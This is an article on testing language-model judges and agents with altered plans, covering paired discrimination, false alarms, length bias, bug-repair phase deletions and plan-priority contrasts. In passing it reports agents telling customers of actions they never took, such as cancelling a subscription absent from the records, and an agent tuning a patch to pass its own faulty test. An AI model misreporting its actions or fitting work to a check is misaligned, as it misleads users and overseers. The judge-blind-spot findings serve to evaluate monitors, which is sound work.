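The reply-only judge couldn't have detected any of the wrong refunds, although it flagged three quarters of them. In the first four rows, the reply is identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge receives the same text both times. It must therefore flag the two runs equally often on average, however capable the model is.

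The flag rates are high because the faults were in the kind of run that the reply-only judge often flagged anyway. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly passed the case on because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. A skipped eligibility check or a wrong amount can occur only in a run with a refund, where the judge was already raising false alarms.

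This is also why the tester should compare each damaged item with its own original. Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate from its overall recall gives 0.61 − 0.33 = 0.28, well above the paired value of 0.16.

Recall can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. Mohammadi later repeated the reply-only test with the same model and instructions on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. A team that tracked only recall would have thought its judge had got worse, though it could never detect these faults.

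The two 14B judges received different instructions and different material to judge, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations of instructions and material. The table shows paired discrimination on the faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps, and its instructions also affected which errors it caught. When it was shown every step but told to judge only the reply, it still caught every skipped check and every wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool.

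Seeing the steps didn't help much with catching invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The step-checking judge went through all six steps, found nothing wrong and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences, the judge caught a promised voucher 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. Testing only the voucher would have made the judge look excellent at catching false promises, so a tester should write each kind of damage in several ways.

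### Changes that a judge can see but can't check

A judge may see the damaged text but have no way of knowing that it is wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the paired design on agents that work with electronic health records. Six judges, with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, were tested on 193 clean runs and 416 faulty ones. The faults included ordering a tenfold overdose, acting on the wrong patient's record and skipping a required laboratory check.

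The table gives results across all six judges, which had to examine each step for errors.

| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
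| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer were no better at detecting faults that had changed it. A wrong laboratory value can look as plausible as the right one, and these judges had nothing to compare it with. Showing judges the tool calls as well helped, but they still flagged 39% of the clean runs. Adding the record system's responses made the largest difference to false alarms and to the detection of faults that had changed the answer.

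Showing judges the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and Ghafouri found that it made them worse at spotting wrongly reported values. Perhaps the agent's explanation made the wrong value more convincing. This is a reason to be careful, when testing plans, about showing the judge any justification the planner wrote for its steps.

Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits to clean runs, such as reordering the fields in a request or adding a zero to the end of a decimal. Controls like these show whether a judge reacts to all changes, even harmless ones, which paired discrimination on faulty runs can't show.

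### Correct flags and real faults

A language-model judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked 1,131 flags that language-model judges had raised on steps in agents' customer-support and data-analysis work. The annotators fully agreed with 555 (49%). Another 289 (26%) were on the right step but gave a wrong or inadequate explanation, and the remaining 287 (25%) should not have been raised.

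A test that counts only flags would treat the first two groups as equally good. If engineers will use the judge's explanations to repair plans, the tester should also check whether the judge names the right step and describes the problem correctly. Mohammadi's step-checking judge, for example, detected 257 faults but gave the wrong fault type for 74 of them.

The judge's settings matter too. Pisupati and colleagues ran one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, at both low and high reasoning effort. From their counts, about 41% of its flags were unjustified at low effort and 16% at high effort. The annotators reviewed only the flags, so these figures don't measure how many errors the judge missed.

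Faults that testers insert may also be easier to catch than the ones agents make themselves. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 customer requests as the agent. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these early stops, compared with 44 of the 50 inserted ones in the same set of tests. The inserted early stops all ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request, while the real ones that the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. This difference could plausibly explain the gap, though 13 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

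### Padding and length

A judge that simply preferred longer plans would do well in a removal test. Padding can check for this, because it makes a plan longer without making it better.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, added repeated sentences to the end of good written answers. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, saw each original answer alongside its padded version and chose between them. KC padded ten answers in each of four languages by two different amounts, and showed each pair in both orders in case the judge favoured whichever answer came first. This made 40 comparisons per language. The judge preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of the English comparisons, 17.5% of the Arabic and Swahili ones and 25% of the Hindi ones.

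With only ten answers per language, the differences between languages are uncertain. KC also combines several results into one reliability score, but the formula penalises a preference for padding only above 50%, so the padding results did not affect any of the reported scores. A tester should report the padding result separately.

Some larger models have a much stronger preference for length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge should have called a tie. Soumik measured this preference by subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one.

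| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

When the shorter answer was instead an incomplete copy of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So even the judges that were nearly neutral about length, or favored shorter answers, could detect missing content.

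The Microsoft test also used GPT-4o, whose near-neutral result makes it less likely that the judge marked down shortened plans merely for being short. That result came from written answers, though, and may not hold for plans. Four of the five judges also strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, so a tester should give the original and damaged plans the same layout.

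There is less evidence about padded trajectories. KC defines one edit that adds repeated steps to a trajectory and another that removes a step from the middle, but reports no results for either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that judges often favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They call this "effort bias". It suggests that extra steps can lead a judge to favour a trajectory even when those steps achieve nothing.

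To check whether a judge is just reacting to a plan's length, a tester can replace an essential step with a useless one, such as "boil the water" with "check that the mug is clean". The plan still has the same number of steps, so a judge that marks it down isn't just reacting to length. The tester should also add the useless step to an intact plan and check that the score doesn't rise.

Judges can also be less accurate when the input is long. Wang and colleagues gave judges 1,171 pairs of trajectories and asked which was better, running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. It declined most for judges that had to read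 two trajectories at once, probably because the second roughly doubled the amount of text.

The language-model judges' results did not rise or fall steadily with the number of turns in the trajectory. They averaged 60% on trajectories of one to five turns, 72% on those of 16 to 20, and 66% on those of 31 or more. The kinds of task also changed with length, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length. Inserting the same fault into short and long versions of the same plan could isolate it.

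### Running the test

The tester should give the judge each original and each damaged plan separately, with the same prompt. If the prompt includes the reference plan, the undamaged plan should be an acceptable regenerated plan rather than a copy of the reference, since spotting an exact match is too easy.

Suppose a team takes 80 acceptable plans, deletes one essential step from a copy of each, and has the judge check both versions. The judge flags only the damaged plan in 50 pairs, only the clean plan in 2, both in 10 and neither in 18. It has flagged 60 of the 80 damaged plans, so its recall is 75%, and 12 of the 80 clean plans, so its false-alarm rate is 15%. Paired discrimination is (50 − 2)/80, or 0.60. If a judge gives scores instead of flags, the team can run the same test and report the average drop in score from each clean plan to its damaged version.

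The team should also report the false-alarm rate, because paired discrimination doesn't measure how many harmless plans engineers will have to inspect. Estimating that rate requires many clean plans. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong if only 5% of runs were faulty.

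Repeated runs show how much the verdicts vary by chance, but they don't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Mohammadi tried taking the majority verdict of three runs, which tripled the time and gave no measurable improvement. The majority verdict missed 42 invented promises, and all three runs missed 32 of them. The team should also repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the software that runs the model.

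Finally, testers should split the results by whether the judge could have detected the damage. In the tea plan, whether the judge could detect that "boil the water" is missing depends on what it receives.

| What the judge receives | How it could detect the missing step |
|---|---|
| Only the message "Your tea is ready" | It can't, because the message is the same either way |
| The goal and the damaged plan | It has to know that making tea requires boiling water |
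| The goal, the damaged plan and the reference plan | It can compare the two plans |

In the first case, paired discrimination should be close to zero. If it is clearly higher over many pairs, something else in the input, such as a file name or a layout difference, is probably revealing which plans are damaged. The team should fix that before trusting the other results. The other two cases need separate scores, because a judge that can find a missing step by comparing the plan with the reference plan may not notice it without the reference.

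## Testing agents that are given altered plans

A judge only has to notice that "boil the water" is missing from the tea plan, but an executor has to make the tea. The tester therefore has to record whether the agent boiled the water and whether the tea was good, and compare both with the agent's default behaviour.

### The bug-repair experiment

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories of agents repairing bugs under different versions of a plan. The agents ran in SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. Most of the work used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public software projects, each with tests to check whether a repair works. The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model. Much stronger models now exist, so the success rates below are weak evidence of what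 today's agents can repair.

The standard plan is the usual one of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. The other seven settings were:

- no plan
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with patching moved ahead of reproduction
- the plan with runs of the project's existing tests added at the start and end
- the plan with a written summary of the changes added at the end
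- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps

Agents got the same general plan for every bug, so deleting a phase removes a quarter of the plan and affects many actions. This is a much coarser edit than deleting one step from a troubleshooting workflow.

To measure compliance, software assigns each action to a phase and calculates three scores:

coverage = planned phases the agent carried out / planned phases

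order = largest number of planned phases that first occur in the planned order / planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + other kinds of phase the agent added)

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores. The agent mentioned earlier, which tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code, started reproduction at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. It covered every planned phase and added none, but only three of the four fit the planned order, so its order score is 0.75 and its compliance is 0.91. Another agent skipped reproduction and validation. Each skipped phase counts against both coverage and order, so both scores are 0.5 and its compliance is 0.63.

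Fidelity scores need careful interpretation because adding even a useful phase lowers them. Devstral-small followed the standard plan almost perfectly but had a fidelity of about 0.80, because one extra kind of phase lowers the score to that level in a four-phase plan. The extra phase was often running the project's existing tests, which is good practice.

Compliance can also rise without any change in the agent's behaviour. An agent that always navigates, patches and validates has a coverage of 0.75 under the standard plan and 1.00 under the plan without reproduction. GPT-5 mini's coverage on the bugs it fixed rose from 0.72 to 0.95 when reproduction was removed. At least part of that rise probably occurred because the model usually skipped reproduction even under the standard plan.

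### What happened when phases disappeared

The first row of the table shows the share of bugs each model fixed under the standard plan. The other rows show how that share changed.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.3% | 64.8% | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| No plan | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Substantially lower | Substantially lower, with the largest drop |
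| No reproduction | Notably lower | Notably lower | Lower | Much lower |
| No validation | Much lower | Lower, but less so than without reproduction | Slightly lower | Lowest of the four models |

The two DeepSeek models followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral-small, yet their performance dropped more when it was removed. Without a plan, they mostly went straight from navigating to patching. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already worked roughly as the plan describes, so removing it hurt their performance less.

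Moving the patch step ahead of the reproduction step moderately lowered success for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 fixed bugs to 196, but Liu and colleagues found that chance could explain the difference.

Devstral-small seems to have mostly kept to the old order (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate). An agent that always did so would have three of its four phases in the newly planned order, for an order score of 0.75. Devstral-small scored exactly 0.75 on the bugs it fixed, with coverage of 0.99. A tester who looked only at its success rate might conclude that the reordered plan was slightly worse, even though the agent had hardly followed it.

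### Why an incomplete plan can do worse than none

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small performed only slightly worse without a plan, but notably worse with a plan that lacked only the reproduction phase. This seems odd, since three quarters of a good plan ought to help more than no plan.

The trajectories suggest a possible explanation, since both models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out reproduction. With no plan, they fell back on habits from training, which included some reproduction. Given a list of three phases, they seem to have treated it as complete and reproduced bugs less often.

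Deleting one phase can also weaken another. Under the plan without reproduction, DeepSeek-V3's coverage was about 0.67, or two of the plan's three phases. Navigation and patching nearly always happen, so the missing phase must usually have been validation. Liu and colleagues define validation to include running the tests written during reproduction, so without those tests, part of it can't be carried out. However, DeepSeek-V3 also tends to skip validation when it has no plan, and that tendency may explain the result just as well.

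With GPT-5 mini, the agent used the validation phase to detect bad patches and try again. Without that phase in the plan, it tended to submit them too early.

A complete plan can also do harm. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues inspected cases that held up across repeated runs and found that the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, then keep changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

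They find this interesting but also worrying, because a model that can fix a bug without investigating it may have seen the solution during training. In that case, the plan led the model to attempt work it couldn't do well instead of giving an answer it had memorized.

Adding sensible phases didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 performed worse when its plan began with running the existing tests. The long test output seems to have shifted its attention from the bug to setting up the test environment.

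### DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls

DeepSeek-R1's results are the weakest evidence here about missing phases. An agent acts by writing tool calls in a fixed format, but DeepSeek-R1 often wrote them as ordinary text, which SWE-agent couldn't execute. Runs ended after repeated errors.

This happened in 349 of the 500 runs without the reproduction phase. If none of those runs fixed its bug, DeepSeek-R1 could have fixed at most 151 bugs, or 30%. At its usual success rate of 39.4%, it would have fixed about 60 of the 151. The malformed calls alone could therefore account for a very large fall in its success rate.

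Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the reproduction phase destabilised the model's interaction with SWE-agent. But malformed calls occurred in even more runs, 413, when the plan kept all four phases and only added a summary at the end, so the problem can occur without a missing phase.

The runs with reminders give similar evidence. In DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, coverage was 0.68 under the standard plan but only 0.28 when the same plan was repeated every five steps. Nothing was missing from that plan, and reminders improved success for the models overall, yet DeepSeek-R1's failed runs seem to have stopped much earlier. Perhaps any change to the prompt disrupted the model's formatting, or perhaps the model was served differently in different batches of runs.

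An earlier release had the same weakness. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), by METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, reports that the model occasionally struggled to call functions correctly in tests that did not involve edited plans.

The claim that a bad plan is worse than no plan therefore rests mainly on the results from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. For DeepSeek-R1, a tester would want to report malformed calls as a separate outcome, then compare the plans again using only the runs where the calls worked. That comparison would still be imperfect, because the remaining runs may involve easier bugs.

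### How much identical runs differ

Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and checked which bugs had the same result each time.

| Model | Bugs with the same result in all three runs | Bugs whose result changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 401 | 99 (20%) |
| Devstral-small | 308 | 192 (38%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 323 | 177 (35%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 287 | 213 (43%) |

Given these figures, DeepSeek-V3's gain of five bugs is well within the range expected from run-to-run variation. When a bug's result changes across three runs, two of the three pairs of runs differ on it. Any two DeepSeek-V3 runs should therefore differ on about 118 bugs, two thirds of the 177 whose results changed. If each difference is equally likely to favour either run, the two runs' total successes will usually differ by at most about 21 bugs (1.96 × √118).

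The real variation may be larger. The researchers compared the repeated runs using McNemar's test, which looks at the bugs that only one of two runs solved and checks whether one run solved significantly more of them. They found significant differences even though the plan was the same. If chance affected each bug independently, that result should be rare. Something shared by a whole run may have changed, such as the service providing the model. If a tester runs all the intact plans on Monday and all the damaged ones on Thursday, such a change will look like an effect of the damage.

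Repeating the runs also shrank the list of bugs that the agents fixed only without a plan. Counting only bugs that an agent never fixed with the standard plan reduced the totals to 4 for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1. That leaves 31 of the original 96 cases, and some of those could still be luck, because an agent that fixes a bug one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.

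The main patterns remained when the researchers compared only bugs with stable results. In a smaller check on 31 problems from the harder SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. That sample is too small to establish whether each edit has the same effects there.

### When removing a plan changes nothing

Suppose a tester deletes "boil the water" from a plan and the agent still boils the water just as often. The agent may not have been reading the plan, or it may follow every instruction and also boil it by habit when the plan omits that step.

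Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, measured how misleading this can be. They chose 160 tasks in which an agent had two useful pieces of information to look up, in either order. Most were simulated customer-service requests for a shop or an airline, and the rest were travel, office, messaging and banking tasks from a collection called AgentDojo. In one shop task, a customer wants to change one order (target A) and cancel another (target B). One plan put A first, and an otherwise identical plan put B first.

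The researchers ran each plan twice and also ran the task without a plan. They did this for two wordings of each pair of plans and with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, for a total of 3,200 short runs. Each run stopped when the agent looked up a target or did something else that settled the outcome. In one set of five runs by Luna on the task with two orders, both A-first runs opened order A and both B-first runs opened order B, as the plans directed. The run without a plan opened order A.

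Let p_A(plan A) be the share of runs in which the agent chose target A under the A-first plan, and likewise for the other conditions. The removal contrast is:

R_A = p_A(plan A) − p_A(no plan)

The priority-switching contrast is:

D_A = p_A(plan A) − p_A(plan B)

Subtracting and adding p_A(no plan) in the second formula gives:

D_A = [p_A(plan A) − p_A(no plan)] + [p_A(no plan) − p_A(plan B)]

The first bracket is R_A. The second is the distance between the agent's default behaviour and its behaviour under the B-first plan. A test that only removes the A-first plan measures the first bracket but not the second.

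For Luna on the shop tasks, the agent chose A in 90.89% of runs under the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% under the B-first plan. The contrasts, in percentage points, are:

R_A = 90.89 − 84.90 = 5.99

D_A = 90.89 − 0.26 = 90.63

The remaining 84.64 points are the gap between the default and the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan made little difference because Luna nearly always chose A without it, but replacing it with the B-first plan changed almost every choice.

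The default also limits how large the removal contrast can be. Luna already chose A in 84.90% of runs, so no plan could have raised that rate by more than 15.10 points. On the airline tasks, the A-first plan raised it by 9.82 points, which looks small but is close to the maximum possible increase of 10.71 points.

A tester who happened to remove the B-first plan would have reached the opposite conclusion. The table gives the contrasts in percentage points, and R_B is the removal contrast for choosing B under the B-first plan.

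| Tasks and model | Chose A with no plan | R_A | R_B | D_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Luna | 84.90% | 5.99 | 91.41 | 90.63 |
| Shop, GPT-5.4 mini | 75.52% | 5.73 | 76.30 | 76.82 |
| Airline, Luna | 89.29% | 9.82 | 100.00 | 99.11 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 71.43% | 24.11 | 91.96 | 92.86 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 66.67% | 18.75 | 48.61 | 67.36 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 66.67% | 20.83 | 57.64 | 68.75 |

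If the agent always chose exactly one of the two targets, D_A would equal R_A + R_B. In practice it sometimes looked up something else, looked up both at once, made an error or replied without using a tool. Let p_O be the share of runs with any of these other outcomes. Because p_A = 1 − p_B − p_O in every condition, the second bracket becomes R_B + p_O(plan B) − p_O(no plan), and:

D_A = R_A + R_B + p_O(plan B) − p_O(no plan)

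For Luna on the shop tasks, this is 5.99 + 91.41 − 6.77 = 90.63. The last term is negative because other outcomes fell from 12.50% with no plan to 5.73% with the B-first plan. A plan can therefore raise the rate of a chosen action partly by making other outcomes less frequent. For GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, about 23 of the 92 points in R_B came from this reduction in other outcomes. A tester who dropped the "other" runs from the analysis would have missed it.

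The identity is just arithmetic and doesn't show why an agent chose A in any particular run under the A-first plan. The agent may have followed the plan or its habit, since both lead to the same action. The B-first plan adds evidence that the agent would have responded to a different instruction at that point.

Sometimes an agent does disregard the instruction. In a hotel-booking task from AgentDojo, one plan put ratings first and the other put prices first. Luna looked up the prices in all five runs of one wording, including both runs where the plan put ratings first, so changing the priority had no effect there.

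### Changing the default by reversing a list

An agent's default may depend on details unrelated to the plan. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used 40 shop and airline tasks in which the agent first received a list of the customer's orders or reservations. Target A was the first record in the list and target B was the last. They then showed the agent the same records in reverse order, leaving the plans and everything else unchanged. They also added a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and ran each condition three times.

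With no plan, Luna chose target A in 96.7% of runs on the shop tasks when A was at the top of the list, and in none when A was at the bottom. Across the six combinations of model and task type, reversing the list lowered the default rate of choosing A by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. The agents mostly seem to have started with whichever target was listed first.

The removal contrasts swapped as a result. For Luna on the shop tasks, reversing the list raised R_A from 3.3 points to 100.0 and lowered R_B from 100.0 points to zero. A tester could report that removing the A-first plan had almost no effect or the largest possible effect, depending on how a database had sorted its records.

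The switching contrast, D_A, was 100.0 points in both list orders for five of the six combinations and 96.7 in both for the sixth. D_A doesn't use the no-plan runs, so a change in the default doesn't automatically alter it. The agents could still have followed the plan less often when the list order worked against it, but on these tasks they didn't.

These tasks involved a single early choice, and the plan stayed in view throughout. The result may therefore not apply to the fortieth step of a long repair job, where the model also has to handle file contents and error messages.

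### Doing what the plan asks and finishing the job

Following a plan is useful only if the agent completes the task, so Li and colleagues ran agents on 40 tasks from start to finish. They used three models and three runs per condition, for a total of 1,080 runs. The table below shows three of the nine combinations. The first result column gives D_A in percentage points, and the others give the share of runs that completed the task.

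| Tasks and model | D_A | No plan | A-first plan | B-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Airline, Gemini | 100.0 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini | 33.3 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

On the shop and airline tasks, the plans changed the success rate by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points compared with no plan, and every 95% interval included or touched zero. Much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. There were 15 shop tasks with three runs each, so Luna's 80.0%, 77.8% and 75.6% are 36, 35 and 34 successes out of 45. Results this coarse could easily miss a useful benefit or real harm.

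The largest change was on AgentDojo, where Gemini succeeded in all 36 runs without a plan but in only 29 with the B-first plan. This drop of 19.4 percentage points comes from just 12 tasks in four simulated settings.

The researchers deliberately chose tasks that allowed the two lookups in either order, so it isn't surprising that the order had little clear effect on success. Their results are consistent with the losses in the bug-repair experiment, where the edits removed work that the agents often needed. Agents can closely follow a harmless change to a plan without any change in their success, so testers can only use success to judge the plan's value if they alter something that matters to the task.

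Plans can also change how many tokens an agent uses. On the airline tasks, Gemini averaged 90,700 tokens per run without a plan, 133,800 with the A-first plan and 138,500 with the B-first plan. It succeeded about equally often in all three conditions.

A further experiment on 60 tasks showed that removing a whole plan takes away more than its priorities. A single sentence naming the first target was enough to produce D_A values of 86.7 to 100.0 points on the shop and airline tasks, so a strong response to a full plan may be a response to one sentence of it. The surrounding text also had an effect. When the researchers kept the general guidance but removed any mention of which target came first, GPT-5.4 mini chose target A on the airline tasks 26.7 points more often than with no plan.

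### Removing parts of a skill file

Coding agents often receive "skills", reusable files of instructions that software adds to the agent's prompt. Much of a skill consists of rules and examples instead of ordered steps, so it isn't quite a plan. But as with plans, testing a skill is difficult because a longer prompt might change an agent's behaviour whatever it contains.

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public skills for web development on 50 projects. Each project has 20 tasks that build on one another, and the agent gets two attempts at each task. Two people judged which skills suited which projects, leaving 117 matching pairs. The agent worked on each project with no skill, with the matching skill, and, to control for length, with an irrelevant skill whose length was within 5% of the matching one's.

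The effect of the matching skill then splits into two parts:

matching skill − no skill = (irrelevant skill − no skill) + (matching skill − irrelevant skill)

This step adds and subtracts a reference condition, as in the derivation of the identity for priorities. The first bracket estimates the effect of the extra text, and the second estimates the effect of the content. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks the agent completed within two attempts.

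| Model | Total effect | Extra text | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

On average, the matching skills made all four models slightly worse, though the total effect on GPT-5.1 was not clearly different from zero. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen, an irrelevant skill did about as much harm as the matching one, so the harm had little to do with the matching skill's advice. Without the irrelevant skill as a control, a tester would probably have blamed that advice.

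Yang and Fan conclude that the other two models were misled by the content, but the evidence for this is weaker. The content effects of −1.1 and −1.4 are hardly larger than Claude Sonnet 4's −0.9, which was not distinguishable from zero. An irrelevant skill also contains instructions for some other kind of project, and a model that tries to follow them may do worse. The "extra text" column may therefore include some effect of bad advice as well as the effect of extra length.

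The losses were most consistent on easy tasks, where they ranged from 4.0 to 10.7 points. The researchers' explanation is that an agent whose first attempt fails can often succeed by trying a different structure, but a skill that prescribes the structure may lead it to repeat the same choice. This resembles the problem with faulty reproduction tests.

Yang and Fan tested which parts of a skill matter by taking five pairs in which the skill had helped and removing one part at a time: the rules about what to do, the warnings about what to avoid ("anti-patterns"), or the example code. They tested each pair with four models, giving 20 combinations. A positive figure means the agent did worse without that part. Brackets show 95% intervals.

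| Part of the skill | All four models | Without Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole skill | +5.1 [1.0, 9.3] | +6.1 [1.6, 10.9] |
| Rules | 0.0 [−5.1, 4.9] | +4.6 [1.1, 8.4] |
| Warnings | +3.1 [−3.3, 9.8] | +6.1 [0.3, 12.9] |
| Examples | −0.7 [−5.6, 3.6] | +4.2 [2.0, 6.8] |

Warnings look the most useful, though the interval for their effect across the 20 combinations includes zero. A test that counted individual tasks found the effect significant, but the interval is probably the safer guide because tasks within a project depend on one another and aren't separate pieces of evidence.

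For the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4, the effects of the parts add up to 14.9 points, but the whole skill added 6.1, so the parts' effects can't be read as shares of the total. Removing any one part seems to have eliminated most of the benefit, perhaps because each part helps explain the others. Single deletions from a block plan can likewise overstate how much each deleted piece contributes.

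Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, did better without the examples, by about 15 points on average, as a comparison of the two columns implies. The examples took up by far the most tokens of any part, and this model had done worse with any long block of text, relevant or not. Deleting the examples may therefore have helped only by shortening the prompt. Ruling that out would require replacing them with filler of equal length.

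A tester also can't assume that a skill tested on one model will have the same effect on another. The effects of the same skill on the same project were almost uncorrelated between models, with all correlations between -0.12 and 0.12. In the most striking case, a database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's success by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22.

### Controls for testing an executor

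The tea plan shows why deleting a step should be combined with other tests. The invented figures below give the share of runs in which each of three agents boils the water.

| Plan given to the agent | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact plan | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| "Boil the water" deleted | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| No plan | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Alternative plan: steep the tea overnight in cold water | 3% | 3% | 94% |

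Agents 1 and 3 still boil water when that step is deleted from the plan. Agent 1 does so out of habit but follows the alternative plan when given one, while agent 3 boils water whatever the plan contains, so only the alternative plan distinguishes them. Agent 2 also boils water out of habit when it has no plan, but it often stops when given a plan that omits the step. Comparing the intact plan with no plan would have missed this change in agent 2's behavior.

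The alternative plan should be one that a sensible agent could accept. If the tester writes "pour in cold water and serve immediately", an agent may refuse because the instruction is bad, not because it failed to read it. A plan for cold-brewed tea gives the agent no such reason to refuse, since cold-brewed tea is a real drink. Li and colleagues solved the problem by choosing tasks where both priorities were legitimate.

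To control for length, the tester replaces the deleted step with neutral text. Losing three words from a six-step plan is unlikely to matter, but a deleted phase or set of examples may run to hundreds of words. The filler shouldn't contain instructions, and using two different fillers helps show whether either one has its own effect.

The plan's text also needs to stay in the same place in the prompt. In the bug-repair experiment, the reminders repeated the plan, lengthened the prompt and moved the instructions closer to the agent's next action, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes. A tester could separate their effects by giving some agents a reminder of equal length with no plan in it, and others the same plan once, at a later point. When testing a damaged plan with reminders, the tester should repeat it exactly as often as the intact one.

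Giving the agent a reworded plan shows how much it reacts to phrasing. If rewording the step "boil the water" lowers the success rate by four points, a five-point drop after deleting that step is weak evidence that its content mattered. The rewording has to pass the earlier checks that it kept the tool names and quantities.

Finally, every condition needs repeated runs, including the intact plan. Running the conditions in a shuffled order protects against changes in the model service partway through. Li and colleagues did this in their later experiments. More runs of the same tasks can't replace more tasks. Three runs each of 40 tasks give 120 results per condition but still cover only 40 situations, so the tester should average the runs within each task before comparing conditions.

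If the budget won't cover every run, the filler and rewording runs can wait until a deletion has an effect that needs explaining. If a deletion has no effect, the first runs to add are those with no plan and those with an alternative plan.

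## What reactions to edits show about procedural understanding

In the invented tea results, one agent often failed to boil the water when that step was missing from its plan, and another boiled it whatever its plan contained. Neither result shows whether the agent knew why the water should be boiled.

Procedural understanding is the ability to say which steps of a plan depend on which, why the goal needs each one, and what can change safely. Someone who understands the tea plan can say that pouring the water depends on filling the kettle, that boiling matters because cold water makes poor tea, and that the tea bag can go in the cup before the water. They can also say that a kettle full of freshly boiled water makes the first two steps unnecessary. This definition is based on what a system can do, and a system may have some of these abilities but not others.

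### From selective reactions to understanding

Most perturbation tests observe something narrower. A judge lowers its score when the boiling step disappears and leaves the score alone when somebody rewords the step. Treating that as evidence of understanding takes four premises:

1. The labels are correct, so the deleted step really mattered and the rewording really kept the meaning.
2. The system reacts more to content-changing edits than to meaning-preserving ones.
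3. It does so because of what the step contributes to the goal, and not because of something that tends to go with it, such as the plan's length.
4. It would react the same way to other procedures and other edits.

If all four hold, the system can tell safe changes from harmful ones. The tester has to check separately whether the system can also explain the difference.

A paired comparison can show that the reactions differ, but not why they differ. The table lists three other explanations for a good result on the tea plan.

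| Rival explanation | How it produces the right reaction | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | The judge marks down any plan that is shorter than the reference | Delete an unnecessary step, such as "dry the spoon" |
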